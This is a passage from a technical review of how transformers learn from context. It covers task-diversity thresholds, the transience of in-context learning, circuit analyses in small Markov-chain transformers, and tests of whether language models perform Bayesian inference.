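$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j\big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other method, ridge regression, takes no account of the pool. It estimates the weights from the examples alone, pulling them slightly towards zero, and nothing does better on new tasks.

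With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer predicted like the memoriser and did poorly on new tasks. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training examples per task made the transformer more like the memoriser, while above it they made it more like ridge regression.

This complicates the explanation that models learn from context simply because doing so reduces training error. The memoriser has the lowest training error possible, so a transformer above the threshold does well on new tasks partly because it hasn't fully minimised its training error. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely Bayesian explanation. The outcome depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the training objective.

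The threshold fell when the researchers penalised large weights more strongly, and rose when they made the transformer deeper or wider. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) found a comparable switch in transformers trained to predict random sequences in which each item depends only on the one before. Both the transformer and the training set had to exceed a certain size before the model estimated the probabilities from its context.

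### The ability can fade

In-context learning can also disappear with further training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with handwritten characters but extended most runs to up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the original. The ability peaked and then declined, while the training error kept falling. The model had gradually switched to using labels stored in its weights, even though every training sequence contained the answer.

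Making the model deeper did not help it keep the ability. More character classes slowed the decline, as did a moderately skewed distribution. When the team replaced the images with clusters of token vectors from Meta's LLaMA language models, in-context learning was weaker and faded sooner. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

Part of the explanation is that examples of a rare class accumulate over a long training run, as *Toward understanding in-context vs in-weight learning* points out. Once the model has seen enough of them to store the label, it no longer needs the context for that class. This does not explain why a model would switch when both methods could solve the task equally well, as in the 2023 experiments.

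Large language models probably don't lose the ability in this way. Their training text keeps supplying new names, facts and conventions, so there is always something they haven't stored. Current models also still learn from their prompts after very long training. But none of the experiments on fading used ordinary text, so they can't show whether the ability would fade in these models.

### Rival strategies with shared parts

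Some of the same researchers later examined a model's internals while the ability was fading. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third for the model to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

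The model settled on a hybrid strategy that relied partly on memory. It recalled a character's label from training but could produce it only if that label also appeared somewhere in the prompt, no matter which character it was next to. To track the shift from copying to this strategy, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the model gave the swapped label, which is what copying from the matching character produces. Later it gave the original label, as expected from the hybrid strategy.

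The second layer hardly changed during this switch, and its heads copied a label to the output under both strategies. The heads in the first layer had attended to the previous token, which an induction head requires, but now attended to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the second layer had hardly changed by putting its final weights into earlier versions of the model. Those versions behaved much as before, including the ones that were good at in-context learning.

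The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears even though another strategy will eventually replace it. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that could be predicted only by in-context learning, the model got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a model that had settled on the hybrid strategy. So as the hybrid strategy slowly develops, it supplies a part that in-context learning needs, and then it replaces in-context learning. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

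Their analysis also suggested how to make the ability last. The prompt normally contained a different drawing of the character the model had to label, which made matching harder. When they used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

Heads that look like induction heads appeared in the second layer under both strategies, so finding them there is not enough to show that a model is learning from its context.

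### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

The most detailed account of how one model moves between such strategies is *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), published in *Physical Review X* in November. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs on Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, so a ten-by-ten table of probabilities describes it fully. The researchers drew $K$ random tables before training, where $K$ is the task diversity, and generated every training sequence, usually of 256 states, from one of them. They then tested the model on these chains and on newly drawn ones.

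At almost every point in training, the model's predictions were close to those of one of four ideal methods. In the table, G stands for generalising and M for memorising. The number shows whether the method uses the frequencies of single states or of pairs of neighbouring states.

| Phase | How it predicts the next state | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | By how often each state has occurred so far, whatever the current state is | Layer 1 attention averages the sequence, and the layer 1 MLP turns the average into a prediction |
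| M1 | Identifies a training chain from the frequencies of single states, then uses that chain's probabilities for the current state | Layer 1 attention averages the sequence, and both MLPs produce the prediction |
| G2 | By how often each state has followed the current one so far | Statistical induction head |
| M2 | Identifies a training chain from pairs of states, then uses that chain's probabilities for the current state | "Task recognition head": layer 1 encodes pairs, layer 2 attention averages them, and the layer 2 MLP produces the prediction |

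After the sequence 3 7 1 3, a model in phase G1 would favour 3, which makes up half of the sequence, and a model in G2 would favour 7. In M1 or M2, the prediction would depend on which training chain best fits the sequence.

Training began with G1. If $K$ was below about 94, the model went on to memorise. Above that, it developed an induction head and entered G2, but it tended to move on to M2 with further training, so the general ability faded here too. The researchers estimate that G2 becomes permanent at a $K$ of about 7,000. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already described the four phases in this task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy then identified the circuits behind the phases and explained the boundaries between them.

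### How ablation identified the circuits

The researchers treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each term in it can count as a separate connection to a later component. They also split each attention layer into the parts that compute queries, compute keys and copy information.

They then ablated one connection at a time. The model processed 512 sequences, and the researchers replaced the vector passing along that connection with its average over all of them. This removes whatever was specific to a sequence while leaving the rest of the network in working order. They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal prediction $\hat\pi$ and the altered one $\tilde\pi$,

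$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_\tau \hat\pi(\tau) \log \frac{\hat\pi(\tau)}{\tilde\pi(\tau)},$$

which is zero if the two are identical. The connections that mattered most formed a draft circuit for each phase.

A connection can seem unimportant when ablated alone because another one does the same job, so the researchers also ablated everything outside the draft circuit at once. They then tried adding and removing single connections, and corrected three of the four drafts.

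The circuit for G2 differed from the standard induction head. Its second layer matched states using the output of the first layer's MLP, whereas the standard mechanism uses the token and its predecessor directly and needs no MLP at that stage. Both versions compute the same thing, so someone who knew only the standard one would have predicted the behaviour correctly but been wrong about the circuit.

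The circuit for M2 has no matching step. With $s_i$ for the state at position $i$, it computes

$$t = \frac{f(s_1, s_2) + f(s_2, s_3) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n-1}, \qquad \hat\pi = g(t, s_n).$$

The first layer, $f$, turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a "task vector" $t$, which indicates the chain, and the last MLP, $g$, combines $t$ with the current state to make a prediction. The first MLP is essential because if $f$ just added one vector for the previous state to one for the current state, the average would reflect only how often each state occurs, not which states follow which.

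To test this interpretation, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector the model had computed from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model processed another chain's sequence. The model's predictions then followed the chain the vector came from. This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because inserting the vector changed the model's behaviour in a specific, predicted way, while the ablations only impaired it.

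In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, the small M2 circuit could not reproduce the full model's predictions, and adding single connections helped only a little. Inserting task vectors still worked in those models, so the general description seems right for them. But the list of connections is incomplete, even in a transformer with only two layers.

### What sets the two boundaries

The boundary at 94 chains comes from competition during training between a circuit that memorises the chains and an induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and so receives more of training's corrections, and the other stops improving. At $K = 94$, among runs that differed only in their random starting weights, some soon developed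 an induction head and others still had none after 50,000 steps.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each solution. Making the induction head form more slowly roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the boundary about tenfold. These results agree with an earlier paper, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Nallamala, 2025), which traced the switch to differences in learning speed rather than a lack of capacity for memorising.

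Capacity seems to set the upper boundary. The time a model spent in G2 before memorising took over grew roughly as $1/(K_2 - K)^2$, which becomes infinite when $K$ reaches $K_2 \approx 7{,}000$. That value is an extrapolation, and extrapolating instead from the share of chains that models memorised gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the M2 circuit, removing one layer from the final MLP lowered the boundary tenfold, while adding one layer to the MLP that encodes pairs made almost no difference. The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving a chain's probabilities rather than recognising the chain.

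The regression threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks looks more like this upper boundary, because past it further training no longer made models return to memorising. If so, the two kinds of boundary also explain why some researchers observed a race and others a capacity limit.

### Why training finds the induction head

An induction head has two parts that depend on each other. Copying the previous token seems to bring no benefit unless a later head uses the copy, and the later head has nothing to match until the copies exist. Let $\delta$ be the strength of attention to the previous state in the first layer, and $\beta$ the strength of matching in the second. If the benefit depended only on the product $\beta\delta$, gradient descent starting with both at zero would change neither.

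Gibson and colleagues worked out the error near that starting point in a simplified transformer with no MLPs, and found

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta, \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{G1}} - c_\beta\, \beta - c_\delta\, \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{G1}}$ is the error in phase G1 and both coefficients are small but positive. So each part is slightly useful by itself. In a random chain, a state is a little more likely than usual to come back two steps later, and attention to the previous state picks this up. Matching helps slightly as well, because even a plain average of the preceding states contains a faint trace of which states tend to follow which. The two effects slowly strengthen both parts until they start working together, and then the error drops abruptly.

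The researchers checked this by redrawing the second-to-last state of every training sequence at random, which removes the tendency to return after two steps. As they had predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of the training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also gives how long the induction head takes to form, but only for plain gradient descent with a simple way of encoding positions. It leaves out the effects of more sophisticated optimizers.

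Neither of these small advantages has much to do with learning from context, but both happen to push training toward it. This makes it risky to infer from a finished circuit that each part formed because of the job it now does.

### How far this applies to language models

None of these experiments tested a large language model, but the similarities are more than superficial. The small models are also transformers that learn by predicting the next item, and both of their main circuits have likely counterparts in language models. Researchers first identified induction heads in language models, and have also found internal vectors there that represent a task. According to Gibson and colleagues, however, nobody has yet found the circuit that produces and uses such vectors in a language model.

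Text is very different from a Markov chain, where only the current state matters, because the right continuation can depend on something thousands of tokens back. Gibson and colleagues expect further phases in deeper networks trained on data with longer patterns. It is also unclear what $K$ would be for a language model, since text doesn't consist of a fixed number of equally common tasks, and nobody can count the tasks in it. Some appear millions of times and others once, so a language model may well recognise the common ones and learn the rare ones from the prompt. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that it may be impossible to make claims about it that hold in every setting. The numerical thresholds are therefore unlikely to carry over to language models. The idea that diverse data slow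 down memorising, and so give general methods time to develop, is more likely to apply to them.

The ability does not strictly require attention. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2016, before the transformer existed, in which neural networks learned from a few examples without changing their weights, after training designed to require this. Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, on the same characters as their transformers. With the same number of parameters, these networks never did better than chance, but their training data only permitted in-context learning and did not require it.

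The M2 circuit also makes little use of attention, since its second attention layer only takes an average. Gibson and colleagues built a simpler version without attention, which feeds pairs of states directly into an MLP and averages the results. After training on enough chains, it predicted new chains about as well as an induction head would. They suggest that recurrent networks and even networks of chemical reactions could work this way. However, the average had to contain around 100 numbers, enough for the entire ten-by-ten table, because the network must summarise the sequence in a way that works for whichever state it later has to predict from. An induction head, by contrast, can look up just the transitions from the current state.

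## Is the model doing Bayesian inference?

Some of the ideal methods in the experiments above work out which task a sequence probably comes from, then predict accordingly. Bayesian inference is the general theory of how to do this. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises it with Bayes' rule when data arrive:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

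Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $d$ is the data, and $P(d \mid h)$ is how probable the data would be if $h$ were true. The revised probability is the posterior. To predict the next observation $y$, the learner doesn't pick the likeliest hypothesis. It averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by their posteriors:

$$P(y \mid d) = \sum_h P(y \mid h)\,P(h \mid d).$$

To see how the posterior predictive formula works, suppose someone picks one of two urns at random and draws balls from it, putting each ball back. Red balls make up 80% of urn A and 20% of urn B, and the rest are blue. The first three draws are red, red, blue. Urn A produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and urn B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The posterior probability of urn A is therefore 0.128/0.160 = 0.8, and the chance of red on the next draw is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

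A learner who has no idea which urns exist needs a different prior. If every share of red balls from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after $r$ reds in $n$ draws the formula gives

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{r+1}{n+2},$$

which is 3/5, or 0.60. Both answers are correct applications of Bayes' rule, and only the prior differs. More draws need not bring them together. After 20 reds and 10 blues, the first learner is almost certain of urn A and predicts 0.80, while the second predicts 0.66. If the balls really come from a third urn that is two-thirds red, the first learner will stay wrong however many balls it sees.

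### Demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task

In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the task is the urn and the demonstrations are the draws. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that shapes how its text continues. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring the concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the same inference points to nationalities, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prediction is again an average over the possibilities:

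$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

A prompt is strange text, however, because it contains jumps that biographies don't, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps could by accident favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved that enough evidence in each demonstration overcomes this effect. The odds of a wrong concept against the right one fall at least roughly as fast as $e^{-n(s-\varepsilon)}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $s$ is the average evidence in each for the right concept, and $\varepsilon$ is the most evidence the jumps can add for the wrong one. If $s$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, these odds approach zero as $n$ grows. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs also contain evidence about the concept.

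The proof assumes that the model has matched its training distribution exactly and that the training data included the concept behind the prompt. It also assumes that the documents come from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces the text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

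Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) both did better with more and longer demonstrations. In-context learning disappeared when the training data had only one concept, and also when the data contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts. A Bayesian learner would fail on those prompts too, because it would give the new concepts a prior probability of zero, which evidence cannot raise.

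The account also fits the experiments with random labels. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains that the inputs, the set of possible outputs and the format are all evidence about the task, and random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing of inputs with labels. The account fits less well with another case in the same post, in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label vegetables as sports and sports as animals, a task that was surely not in its training data. The post suggests that a concept may have several parts, so that a familiar operation such as swapping labels can combine with familiar categories. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can list in advance all the combinations to which a model gives some prior probability.

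The artificial dataset also produced results that the theory doesn't explain. Changing the order of the same four demonstrations shifted accuracy by 10 to 40%. Three networks predicted ordinary documents about equally well, but on prompts a 12-layer transformer got 85% right, a 16-layer one 89% and an LSTM 96%. The theory describes an ideal predictor of the training data, so it can't explain why networks about equally close to that ideal on ordinary documents differ on prompts.

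### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extended the Bayesian account to cover which strategy a model learns during training. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a fixed pool of tasks. In the first, each sequence consisted of draws from one urn in the pool. The second was linear regression, as in the task-diversity experiments by Raventós and colleagues. In the third, the model saw items labelled 0 or 1, then a noisy copy of one of them, and had to supply that item's label.

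In each setting they compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor's prior contains only the tasks in the pool, while the generalising predictor's is the whole distribution from which the researchers drew the pool. When the pool is just urns A and B, these are the learners whose predictions were 0.68 and 0.60.

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
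|---|---|---|
| Urns | Averages the urns in the pool, weighted by their posteriors | Counts each kind of ball so far and adds one to every count |
| Linear regression | Averages the tasks in the pool, weighted by their fit to the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | In effect, recalls the item's label from training | In effect, copies the label of the matching item in the sequence |

The transformers behaved like one or the other over most of the range. Larger pools moved them towards the generalising predictor, and with pools of intermediate size, longer training moved them back towards the memorising one. These are the task-diversity threshold and the fading of in-context learning, now in the same three settings. Near the boundary, Wurgaft and colleagues describe the output as a mixture:

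$$p(y \mid d) = w\, p_{\text{mem}}(y \mid d) + (1-w)\, p_{\text{gen}}(y \mid d).$$

With $w = 0.25$, a model given red, red, blue would assign red a probability of 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.62.

As the model reads the prompt, each predictor revises its own estimate of the task, but the weight $w$ between the two predictors stays where pretraining set it. A learner that also applied Bayes' rule to $w$ would shift towards the generalising predictor when a prompt fitted none of the tasks in the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled only sequences from tasks in the pool, where such a shift would matter less, and left new tasks for later work.

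### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues also treat pretraining as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as its hypotheses. The longer the training, the more evidence there is for whichever predictor has the lower error (the loss) on the training data. The prior favours the simpler predictor. Put together,

$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big),$$

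where $N$ is the number of training steps, $L$ is a predictor's average loss on the training data and $C$ is its complexity. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how the particular network learns. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes evidence accumulate more slowly than the data do, in line with the way that the loss of neural networks usually falls during training.

Ideally, $C$ would be the length of the shortest program that carries out the predictor, its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can compute this length, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the smallest file size they got. The memorising predictor has to store every task in the pool, so its complexity grows with the pool.

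Early in training, $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the model generalises. The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training data, so the first term eventually overtakes the second, and the model starts to memorise. The switch comes at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(C_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - C_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

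If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the training time before the switch. A larger pool raises the numerator. It can also lower the denominator, because it makes the two predictors more alike. The time to the switch therefore grows faster than the pool and can become practically infinite.

On this view, a model above Raventós and colleagues' threshold may not have trained long enough to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the earlier finding that training such a model further only strengthens generalisation. In their urn setting, models trained on very diverse pools still drifted slowly towards memorising.

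### Predicting the outputs without the weights

To test the formula, the researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to a transformer's outputs at some combinations of pool size and training time, then used the formula to predict the outputs at the others. They did this for 72 variations in MLP width, sequence length and the number of task dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with the transformer on 92% of classifications. For urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. Using the formula did not require the networks' weights, but it did require many of their outputs and exact knowledge of the training tasks.

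Some of this success was easy to achieve, because the outputs almost always lay between two known predictors and the formula only had to find the right position between them. Still, doing so with three numbers across a range of pools and training times is a strong result. The formula is weaker on the effect of network size. Wider MLPs memorised more, and the formula captured this through a lower value of $\beta$, which was fitted to the data rather than predicted by the theory. The researchers regard the link between the length of a program and the difficulty of building it into a transformer as a crucial weakness. They also expect that tasks with more than two strategies, such as the Markov chains with four, would need an extended version of the formula.

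Raventós and colleagues called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training pool. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is optimal for the wider distribution of tasks, and that training can favour it on Bayesian grounds if the prior favours simpler predictors. They ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Their reply is fair, but if researchers can choose the prior after seeing the results, the Bayesian account is harder to refute. A test that doesn't depend on the prior would be more informative.

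### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used such a test. Take a learner that considers the order of the draws irrelevant and gives the next ball a 0.60 chance of being red. Before seeing that ball, it makes one up according to its own probabilities, then predicts the ball after it. An invented red ball will raise the prediction and an invented blue one will lower it, but the average must still be 0.60, because inventing a ball reveals nothing about the urn. This is the martingale property:

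$$P(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1.$$

Both urn predictors have this property. For the generalising predictor, the probability of red moves from 0.60 to 4/6 after an invented red and to 3/6 after an invented blue, and 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.60. For the memorising predictor, it moves from 0.68 to 0.765 or 0.50, and the average, weighted the same way, is 0.68. If a model instead moved from 0.60 to 0.70 or 0.50, the weighted average would be 0.62, so its own invented draws would raise its probability of red on average. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

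They give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients, where the company has a language model predict the other 50 results to decide whether to stop early. The forecast shouldn't depend on which missing patient the model predicts first, but it can if the model's predictions lack the martingale property.

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it generate more, and compared the generated series with those from a Bayesian reference model.

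| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips of a biased or fair coin | 50 | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Flips of a biased or fair coin | 50 | 100 | Failures were more common |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | All models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

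GPT-3.5 also departed from the reference in other versions of the bell-curve test. It did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips, and GPT-4 did even worse. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had undergone it.

A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as it sees more data. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

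The failures on long series are the least damaging, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would do so at least once in 22% of 25-step series and 63% of 100-step series. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short series and removed outliers, which makes the failures on the bell curve and the diagnoses more serious.

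A Bayesian learner could also fail the test if it gave some probability to a trend in the numbers, because it could then rightly predict a different value for the tenth number than for the next. A language model might treat a list of numbers this way, since order usually matters in text. The results therefore count against Bayesian learning from independent examples, which most Bayesian accounts of demonstrations assume, but not against every Bayesian model.

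### Approximately Bayesian

Defenders of the Bayesian account now mostly argue that models approximate Bayesian inference. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concedes that transformers don't do exact Bayesian inference, because changing the order of the demonstrations can change a transformer's answer. If each prediction stays close to that of a Bayesian reference, the model's total error over a sequence will also be close to the reference's, but this doesn't establish whether a given language model's predictions are that close.

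Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, provide a way to measure the distance. When a model predicts a number and the penalty is the squared error, its expected error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction, the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the remaining uncertainty about the task, which no model can avoid. Suppose all urns are equally likely and a model has to estimate the share of red after the draws red, red, blue. The best estimate is 0.60, with an expected squared error of 0.04, the posterior variance. A model that answers 0.68 has an expected squared error of 0.0464, and the extra 0.0064 is its Bayes gap.

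This split holds for every predictor, including one that always gives the same answer, so it doesn't show that transformers are Bayesian. The main theorem does more. For a simplified transformer, it puts an upper limit on the Bayes gap after training on $N$ prompts with $p$ examples each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

$$m^{-2a/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the number of dimensions of an example including its output, and $a$ measures how smooth the target is. More features reduce the first term but increase the second, and more training prompts reduce the last two. Wakayama and Suzuki also proved that uncertainty about the type of task, such as whether the relation is linear, disappears exponentially fast with the number of examples. What remains is the difficulty of estimating the particular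 function.

The simplified transformer gives every example the same attention, so their order can't affect the answer. Falck and colleagues found that real models lack this property. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights for the training data. The theorem therefore shows that one kind of network can come close to Bayesian prediction on tasks like those it was trained on, but it provides little evidence about how close GPT-4 or its successors come.

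Direct tests of language models have continued to find departures from Bayesian inference. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale test and describes a method that stabilises a model's predictions until they are coherent, which implies that they are not coherent to begin with. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) reports tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether the model arrives at a posterior that the researchers know independently. Language models generally violated Bayes' rule across the scenarios tested.

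### Recovering a transformer's prior

Learners with different beliefs about the urn can make the same prediction. Before any draws, a learner who expects urn A or urn B gives red a probability of 0.5. So does one who considers all urns equally likely, and one who is certain that half the balls are red. Comparing predictions can therefore miss differences in the probabilities that learners give to each possible urn.

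In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover these probabilities by having a transformer continue the same sequence many times. For coin flips, they calculate the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares approximates the model's posterior, or its prior if the sequence started empty. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, all equally likely, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After 5 ones and 27 zeros, the posterior closely matched the one that Bayes' rule gives.

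They then studied urns, regression and Markov chains with fixed pools of tasks. With small pools, the recovered priors matched the pools. With larger pools, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalising predictor. With intermediate pools, the models first approached that predictor and later went back to memorising. For urns, the effect of pool size was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions, at least with the short prompts they used.

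On regression prompts with tasks from outside the pool, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues can't say whether the model departed from both or the method stopped working. The method needs long continuations in which order eventually stops mattering. Falck and colleagues found that language models drift in long continuations, so the method may not work on them. Aswadi and colleagues consider this an open question.

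### Changing a belief from inside

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a Bayesian formula to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a certain statement, along with the answers that a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist would give. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that persona would.

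They also used activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. To make the vector, they averaged the activations for prompts that expressed the persona and subtracted the average for contrasting prompts. In their account, the examples are evidence for the persona and steering changes its prior. The two should then add up in the log odds:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{1 - P(\text{persona})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

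Here $b$ is the original prior, $m$ is the strength of steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The researchers fitted the other four numbers for each persona. If $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples without steering, since $\sqrt{36} = 6$. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16 examples.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. It also predicted where the model would switch to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar for sentiment labels with swapped meanings. This is better evidence than a match with outputs alone, because the formula predicted the effect of changing the model's internal state.

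The formula isn't quite Bayes' rule, though. Independent examples that all favour the persona should each multiply the odds by the same factor, so the exponent of $N$ would be 1. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the last. A Bayesian learner could also discount later examples if it treated the examples as partly redundant, but Bigelow and colleagues adopted the discount because earlier work had observed it, rather than deriving it from a prior.

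The formula may have a simpler explanation. The difference between a model's final scores for "yes" and "no" is the log odds of "yes" against "no". Any mechanism would produce this formula if steering adds a fixed amount to that difference and examples add a growing amount, so calling the fixed amount a prior is an interpretation.

Steering worked only up to a certain strength and usually in only one or a few layers. It had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also fitted average behaviour better than individual responses. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model carries out the inference and whether its method resembles any known way of approximating Bayes' rule.

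### What "as if Bayesian" leaves open

When a model's outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor, researchers can infer which prior would justify its answers. They can also predict how many examples the model will need and where it will go wrong, such as on an urn that its prior excludes. The match describes what the model computes but not how. It still limits the possible mechanisms, because the network must preserve whatever information the prediction depends on. For the generalising urn predictor, that is only how many balls of each colour have appeared.

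Many procedures satisfy that limit. One network could keep a probability for each of a thousand possible urns, update them all after every draw, and use them to average the urns' predictions. Another could count the balls and calculate $(r+1)/(n+2)$ without representing any urn. After red, red, blue, both would give red a probability of 0.60, and they would agree almost exactly on every other sequence. For example, the memorising circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain transformer had no separate step for updating each chain's probability.

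The same gap exists in regression. The generalising predictor gives the same answer as ridge regression, but a network could calculate that answer directly from the examples, or start with a poor guess and improve it a little in each layer.

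## Is the model running gradient descent as it reads?

Gradient descent, which developers use to train language models, improves a guess in small steps, each meant to reduce the error. Some researchers think a trained transformer also carries out a version of it during the forward pass, using the demonstrations as training data for a much smaller model that exists only in the activations.

Suppose the task is to multiply by an unknown weight $w$, and the demonstrations are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Half the summed squared error of a guess is

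$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as $w$ increases. Gradient descent moves $w$ in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$w' = w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

At a starting weight of 0, the gradient is −2×1 − 4×2 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step gives a weight of 2, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6, which is correct. With a rate of 0.1, the first step gives a weight of 1 and a prediction of 3, and the second gives a weight of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. With a rate of 0.4, the weight alternates between 4 and 0 indefinitely.

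### Linear functions as a test case

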